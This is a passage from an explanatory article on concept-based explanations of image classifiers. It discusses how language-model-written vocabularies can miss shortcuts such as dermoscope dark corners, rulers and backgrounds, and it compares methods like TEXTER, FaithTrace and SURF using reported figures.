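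Long lists cause two further problems for explanations of this kind. If a list contains both "irregular border" and "ragged edge", erasing one may change nothing because the other still carries the information, so neither looks necessary on its own. The number of concept sets to check also grows quickly. A list of 20 concepts has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, while a list of 200 has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples.

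### Different runs, different lists

A language model writes a different list each time, even when the length and subject are fixed. Shi and colleagues ran their procedure five times for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, using the same GPT-3.5 prompts and the same filters. Each run kept an average of about 17 phrases per class. To measure the overlap between every two lists, they matched phrases one to one and counted a match when the cosine between the phrases' sentence vectors was above 0.75. They then divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts in the two lists combined.

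The average overlap was 0.48. For two lists of 100 phrases, that means about 65 phrases in each list have a counterpart in the other and 35 don't, since 65 / (65 + 35 + 35) is 0.48. Two teams could therefore use the same method on the same images and get explanations based on different concepts.

Agreement on specialist terms may be lower than this figure suggests, because a cosine of 0.75 allows for differences in wording and could easily count "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" as the same concept. Shi and colleagues also report that they recorded no random seed for the lists in their original experiments, so rerunning the prompts won't reproduce them.

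## Can the chosen vocabulary hide what the classifier uses?

It can, and the explanation alone doesn't show when this happens. Most methods rank the phrases on the list and print the top few, even if none of them describes what the classifier uses. If a melanoma classifier relies on a ruler in the photograph and the list contains only dermatologists' terms, the explanation will contain only those terms. Adding the missing word doesn't always help, because a method can still pick the wrong phrase from a good list or attach the right phrase to the wrong feature.

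### How a missing cue gets another name

Suppose a network reduces a skin image to two numbers. The first measures dark corners, the black areas that some dermatoscopes leave around their circular field of view. The second measures how irregular the lesion's border is. The logit for melanoma is 3 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second. An image with pronounced dark corners (1.0) and a slightly irregular border (0.2) has a logit of 3.1, of which the border contributes only 0.1.

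Now suppose the vocabulary contains "irregular border" but not "dark corners". The explanation method represents the phrase as a direction in the network's feature space, and this direction is rarely perfect. If many of the example images with irregular borders also have dark corners, it might be (0.28, 0.96), which leans slightly towards dark corners. The part of the logit that lies along this direction is

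$$(0.28\times 1.0 + 0.96\times 0.2)\times(0.28\times 3 + 0.96\times 0.5) = 0.472\times 1.32 \approx 0.62$$

The explanation lists the border first and assigns it 0.62, about six times its real share. A dermatologist who looks at the lesion will see a slightly irregular border and have little reason to object. The explanation omits the other 2.48 unless the method reports it.

### Artefacts in skin images

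Real skin classifiers rely on such artefacts. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 on images with the lesions completely covered. They searched for the artefacts responsible in ISIC 2019 and 2020, two public collections of dermoscopic images.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and made a heatmap for each image, showing which regions mattered most for the prediction. They used a clustering program to group images with similar heatmaps and similar appearance, then inspected and named the groups. The network often predicted melanoma from dark corners, dark borders, hairs or air pockets, and often predicted a benign lesion from dark borders or rulers. So a ruler beside a melanoma could make this network more likely to miss it. On SynthDerm, a synthetic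 dataset, another network reached 100% accuracy while relying heavily on surgical markings.

None of these artefacts is on the seven-point checklist. Yan and colleagues point out that earlier concept-based models for skin disease considered only clinical concepts, so they couldn't reveal such correlations.

To measure the damage, they built ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 real dermoscopic images in five sets. In each set, every training image of one class has the same artefact, but the test images break this link. When all the training melanomas had dark corners, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 23.5% of the test melanomas. Its accuracy over the two balanced classes was about 61%, so it must have classified nearly all the benign lesions correctly. It had evidently learned to call a lesion benign when the corners were clear.

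### Backgrounds that a list of parts leaves out

A vocabulary of beaks, wings and tails has a different gap, because it has no words for the bird's surroundings. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used Waterbirds-100 to measure how much the surroundings can matter. In the training photographs, landbirds are always on land and waterbirds always on water, while the test photographs include all four combinations of bird and background. They trained a concept-based classifier with five concepts per class, then restricted it either to the concepts related to birds or to the other concepts. The table gives class accuracy in percent.

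| Concepts in use | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.6 | 93.3 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| Only bird concepts | 96.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| No bird concepts | 95.0 | 85.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 |

Without any bird concepts, the classifier still did well when the background matched the training photographs, but it misclassified more than 70% of the other images. An explanation of the full classifier that listed only body parts would have missed the reason for many of its mistakes. Even with only bird concepts, accuracy on waterbirds was 20 points lower on land than on water, so the bird-concept scores probably still carry some information about the background.

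The missing cue can also be something that nobody would think of listing. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, trained a linear classifier for ImageNet on CLIP's image vectors. They set the initial weights for each class to CLIP's vector for the class name, so that training moved the weights from the name towards whatever else helped. To find out what that was, they took phrases from automatic captions of the training images, removed every phrase related to a class, and scored the rest. With w_k for the trained weights of class k and T(c) for the vector of phrase c, the score is

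$$w_k\cdot T(c) - \min_{k'}\, w_{k'}\cdot T(c)$$

A high score means the phrase fits class k much better than it fits its worst-matching class. One of the phrases for "fire truck" was "firemen". The researchers tested it by generating 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. The classifier recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set but only 5.3% of the second, and it classified 93.4% of the second set as fire trucks.

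A list of visible parts for "peafowl" and "fire truck" would contain plumage, wheels and ladders, but probably no firemen. Some methods of writing lists make such omissions more likely. Gong and colleagues told their language model to rate concepts lower if they were shortcuts, such as an unrelated background. This is a reasonable way to discourage a new classifier from using backgrounds, but in a post-hoc explanation of an existing classifier, it would remove the words that could expose a shortcut.

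### From "cushions" to "whisker spots"

Even when a list contains the right word, the method can still choose another. Text-To-Concept compares the phrases with the whole image, so it explained a prediction of "cat" with "cushions". TEXTER, the four-step method that Yamauchi and colleagues proposed instead, returned "whisker spots" for the same picture.

1. It measures how much each neuron contributed to the logit of the predicted class, and keeps the top six.
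2. It generates a new picture, the concept image, that activates these six neurons as strongly as possible while keeping some of the statistics of natural photographs.
3. It runs the concept image through the classifier and maps the resulting features into CLIP's space with the same kind of affine map as Text-To-Concept.
4. It compares the result with 130 candidate phrases and prints the best matches, usually three.

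The first step uses integrated gradients. If a is the vector of activations and z_k is the logit for class k, the contribution of neuron j is

$$a_j \cdot \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{\frac{m}{100}a}$$

The neuron's contribution is its activation times the average slope of the logit as all the activations rise from zero to their actual values. If the logit is linear in the activations, the slope is constant and the contribution is activation times weight.

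Single neurons were poor units for vision transformers. Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether each classifier still predicted the original class when given the concept images. A ResNet-50 did so for 92% of them, but a transformer for only 11%. The transformer reached 99% after they inserted a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Gong and colleagues used to find concepts. But the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79% to 48% for another ResNet-50, trained with the DINO method.

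Another test measured how well each method's phrases matched TEXTER's concept image in CLIP's space. With a ResNet-50, TEXTER averaged 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207, and phrases picked at random from the candidates 0.205. TEXTER had a built-in advantage because it had used that image to choose its phrases and Text-To-Concept had not, so the comparison can't show that TEXTER's phrases are more faithful to the classifier.

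The candidate list also biases the explanation towards features the class is expected to have. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the 130 phrases from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, writes the other 30 with access to the photograph. In one example, the classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, and TEXTER's phrases for the wrong class included "slender antennae". Yamauchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the classifier mistook twig-like fragments in the background for limbs. If they're right, those fragments caused the error, but someone who read only the explanation would look for antennae.

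"Whisker spots" is more plausible than "cushions", but not necessarily more faithful. The photograph affects the concept image only by determining which six neurons TEXTER selects. If one of those neurons responds to cushions because cats in the training images often lay on them, "cushions" could be the correct answer.

### Measuring a phrase's effect on the logit

The same group later addressed this problem with FaithTrace, presented in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026). They argue that similarity in CLIP's space can't show whether a phrase drives the prediction. FaithTrace therefore uses CLIP only to translate a phrase into a direction in the classifier's own feature space, then measures how the logit changes along that direction.

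With W f(x) + b for the classifier's features translated into CLIP's space, as before, the direction for phrase t is the one in which a small change to the features increases the similarity to the phrase fastest:

$$v_t = \frac{\partial}{\partial f(x)}\cos\big(W f(x)+b,\; T(t)\big), \qquad \text{influence} = \nabla z_k \cdot \frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}$$

The influence is the slope of the logit along this direction. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of derivative to test whether stripes matter to "zebra", but they needed photographs to define the direction. In the two-number example, "irregular border" has an influence of 1.32, and "dark corners", with the direction (1, 0), has an influence of 3. If both phrases are on the list, "dark corners" correctly ranks first. If only "irregular border" is on the list, its influence is still positive, but 0.84 of the 1.32 comes from the dark-corner feature.

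Yamauchi and colleagues compared four ways of choosing phrases on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the average influence of the top phrase and how often the influence was negative, meaning that moving towards the phrase lowered the logit it was supposed to explain.

| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, negative | DINO transformer, average | DINO transformer, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
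| Random candidate | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.027 | 78.7% |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | 0.003 | 48.7% |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | −0.008 | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.047 | 4.2% |

FaithTrace necessarily scores highest, because it selects the phrase with the highest influence and the table reports that influence. The other rows are more informative. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept on the ResNet-50, but on the DINO transformer its top phrase pointed away from the predicted class in more than half of cases.

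Random candidates did surprisingly badly, given that the language models wrote them to describe the predicted class. Perhaps, because of the modality gap, a step towards any phrase also moves the features away from where real images lie and lowers the logit. The sign of an influence score would then depend partly on an effect common to all phrases.

The examples are still encouraging. FaithTrace explained a prediction of "goldfish" with "glass aquarium". When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the heron's training photographs do show wetlands. The researchers didn't edit the wetland out of the picture, which would have been a more direct test. FaithTrace could also return these phrases only because the candidates included background phrases. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list may lack the concept that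 matters, and they say this is why some of FaithTrace's own phrases had a negative influence.

### A complete vocabulary with the wrong meanings

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested a complete vocabulary on Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures of objects such as a red striped square. The class depends only on shape, colour and texture, and the vocabulary contains all the shapes, colours and textures. They trained the concept scores in several ways, then predicted the class from the scores with two classifiers. They trained one classifier on the scores and gave the other the correct rule from concepts to classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, both classifiers should succeed.

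| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example images in a very different style | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

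There are 36 classes, so random guessing gives about 3% accuracy. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row because it could learn to use scores that didn't match their names. In the last row, the classifier had perfect accuracy and a complete vocabulary, but its explanations would have been close to meaningless.

(The concept accuracy of 85% in that row looks too good. Most concepts are absent from any given picture, so a detector that rarely reports anything is usually right, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO struggled to detect these simple shapes.)

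Random label errors did almost no harm, while the errors of CLIP and Grounding DINO did a great deal. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition that explains this. Let c̃(x) be the label that the scoring model gives image x, c*(x) the true label and f(x) the network's features. Wrong labels do no harm on average if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x)-c^*(x))\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

Random errors satisfy this condition because they are unrelated to the image content. If a model reports "boat" whenever it detects water, its errors correlate with the water features, and training incorporates them into the score for "boat".

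The researchers suggest ranking scoring models by the correlation between their errors and the features, but this put Grounding DINO first (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP), although it did worst with the correct rule. Another of their checks looks more useful and needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell a concept's example images from the task's own images, and the more easily it succeeds, the less one should trust the concept's score. This measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9. The result suggests that photographs of rulers on desks, for example, may be poor examples for teaching a model to detect rulers in dermoscopic images.

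### Adding artefact and background terms

The obvious remedy for a missing concept is to add it to the vocabulary. Yan and colleagues combined 12 clinical concepts from Derm7pt with the five artefacts they had discovered. They learned a direction for each concept from 70 images with it and 70 without, and replaced the network's last layer with one that received only the 17 concept scores. Dark corners could now appear in the explanations, and they did appear before any correction was made.

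Naming the artefact made no difference to the predictions, so the researchers added a way to forbid it. A user writes a rule such as "do not focus on the dark corners", and training then penalises any effect of that score on the output:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j} H_{ij}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial s_{ij}}\sum_k \hat{y}_{ik}\Big)^2$$

Here s_ij is the score of concept j for image i, ŷ_ik is the output for class k, H_ij is 1 for a forbidden concept and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength. The table gives class accuracy in percent on the five ConfDerm sets.

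| Artefact in the training images | Ordinary network | With named concepts | With named concepts and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners (melanoma) | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders (benign) | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers (benign) | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hairs (benign) | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets (melanoma) | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The gain is large for dark corners and hairs, but for rulers it is well within the spread between runs, which was more than 5 points. In the set with dark corners, the share of melanomas recognised rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. If these figures come from comparable runs, accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to about 81%, but the original model missed about three in four melanomas, too many for it to be useful.

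The rule worked when the last layer was the researchers' logic layer or a small two-layer network, but a plain linear layer with the same penalty reached only 47.1%, which is worse than guessing. Simply editing the linear layer's weights gave 57.2%, and Yan and colleagues say that this kind of editing also hurts the class without the artefact. Deleting a suspicious concept from a linear layer, the standard choice for readable explanations, may therefore not be enough.

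This remedy also requires someone to find the artefact first. The same search on ISIC 2016 revealed dark corners and dark borders, so a team that had examined only that dataset would have had no reason to add hairs or rulers.

### Reporting what the list leaves unexplained

One can at least measure how much is missing without knowing what it is. If an explanation gives each concept a contribution, the contributions should add up to roughly the classifier's output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, built a measure called SURF on this idea. For each class, it adds up the concept scores times their importances and converts the totals into probabilities p̂, which it compares with the classifier's own probabilities p:

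$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - \hat{p}_k|$$

The error is the share of the probability that lands on the wrong classes, from 0 to 1.

They tested the measure on a perfect explanation, copied from the network's own last layer, and on deliberately spoiled ones. The error was 0 for the perfect explanation and rose to 0.862 when they replaced its importances with random numbers. An older measure, from a method called ICE, gave that spoiled explanation a perfect score because it ignores importances. Another, from ConceptSHAP, gave 9% agreement with the classifier for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for a completely random one.

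The same sum also gives the residual, the part of the output that the listed concepts don't account for. In the two-number example, the explanation would read "irregular border 0.62, unexplained 2.48". A dermatologist who sees that 80% of the logit is unexplained knows not to rely on the border. One could then look at the images with the largest residuals. If they all have dark corners, it is clear that the vocabulary needs a phrase for them.

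A residual helps less when a method uses it in the calculation but doesn't show it. Kumar and Ahuja note that three of the methods they tested reproduce the classifier's output only by including a residual that nobody can interpret and that can't go into the explanation.

A small residual doesn't prove that the words are right, either. Of the 0.62 credited to the border, 0.52 is wrongly credited. A long enough list can also shrink the residual to zero whatever its phrases mean, for the same reason that long lists leak information.

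### Discovering features before naming them

The third remedy is to find the network's features first and name them afterwards, as Gong and colleagues also do. Rao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors for a large collection of web pictures. They then named each direction it had learned after the word with the closest text vector, chosen from the 20,000 most common English words. A linear classifier on these features reached 72.9% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe. Because the features are found before they are named, leaving a word off the list can't remove a feature from this model.

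The names still depend on the vocabulary. When the researchers removed "bridge" from it, two bridge features got the names "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a famous arch bridge, and Lisbon has a famous suspension bridge. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the features got those names instead. By the same logic, if the vocabulary contained only dermatologists' terms, a feature for rulers would get the closest medical term.

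A low similarity between a feature and its name gives some warning that the name may be wrong. In a user study, people found that features with low similarity were less consistent and that their names tended to be less accurate. A method could therefore leave poorly matched features unnamed and show example pictures instead. If a feature responded to rulers, a dermatologist could see that from the pictures at a glance.

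Discovered concepts don't necessarily reflect what the classifier uses. Kumar and Ahuja tested seven discovery methods on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects, using five concepts per class. The table shows the SURF error and how often the concepts' summed contributions gave the same class as the network.

| Method | Same class as the network | SURF error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
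| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

ICE's explanations pointed to the right class 98.9% of the time but misplaced 63% of the probability. Some of this error may come from scale. If every contribution were too small by the same factor, the probabilities would be wrong but the ranking of concepts would still be right. Scale can't explain all of the error, though, because ICE's ranking of the classes had a correlation of only 0.09 with the network's. The sparse autoencoder did best, which gives some support to Rao and colleagues' approach. However, the benchmark covers only the last layer and doesn't test the concepts' names.

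Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, try to get names and faithfulness together by fixing the names first and fitting them to the unchanged classifier. A language model proposes 25 phrases per class, including some for the context. CLIP then scores each phrase at each position in the image, with a small red circle marking the position. These scores form a matrix S, and the method looks for a matrix W with no negative entries that makes

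$$A \approx S\,W^{\top}$$

where A holds the classifier's activations at every position. Each column of W is the activation pattern that goes with one phrase. For a new image, the method keeps W and works out how much of each pattern the activations contain.

The researchers tested this on 500 ImageNet classes. They inserted the most important concepts to see whether these were enough to restore the prediction, and deleted them to see whether the prediction got worse. The method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion, while FACE, which discovers concepts without naming them, scored 0.952 and 0.939. Naming the concepts therefore did little harm on these measures, although Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests are unreliable because they give the network features unlike those of any real image.

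The approach can still mislead if the list omits a concept the classifier uses. The fit is meant to reproduce all the activations, including those that respond to a dark corner. If none of the 25 phrases mentions dark corners, those activations end up in the patterns of whichever phrases CLIP happened to score highly there, and a close fit would make the explanation look complete.
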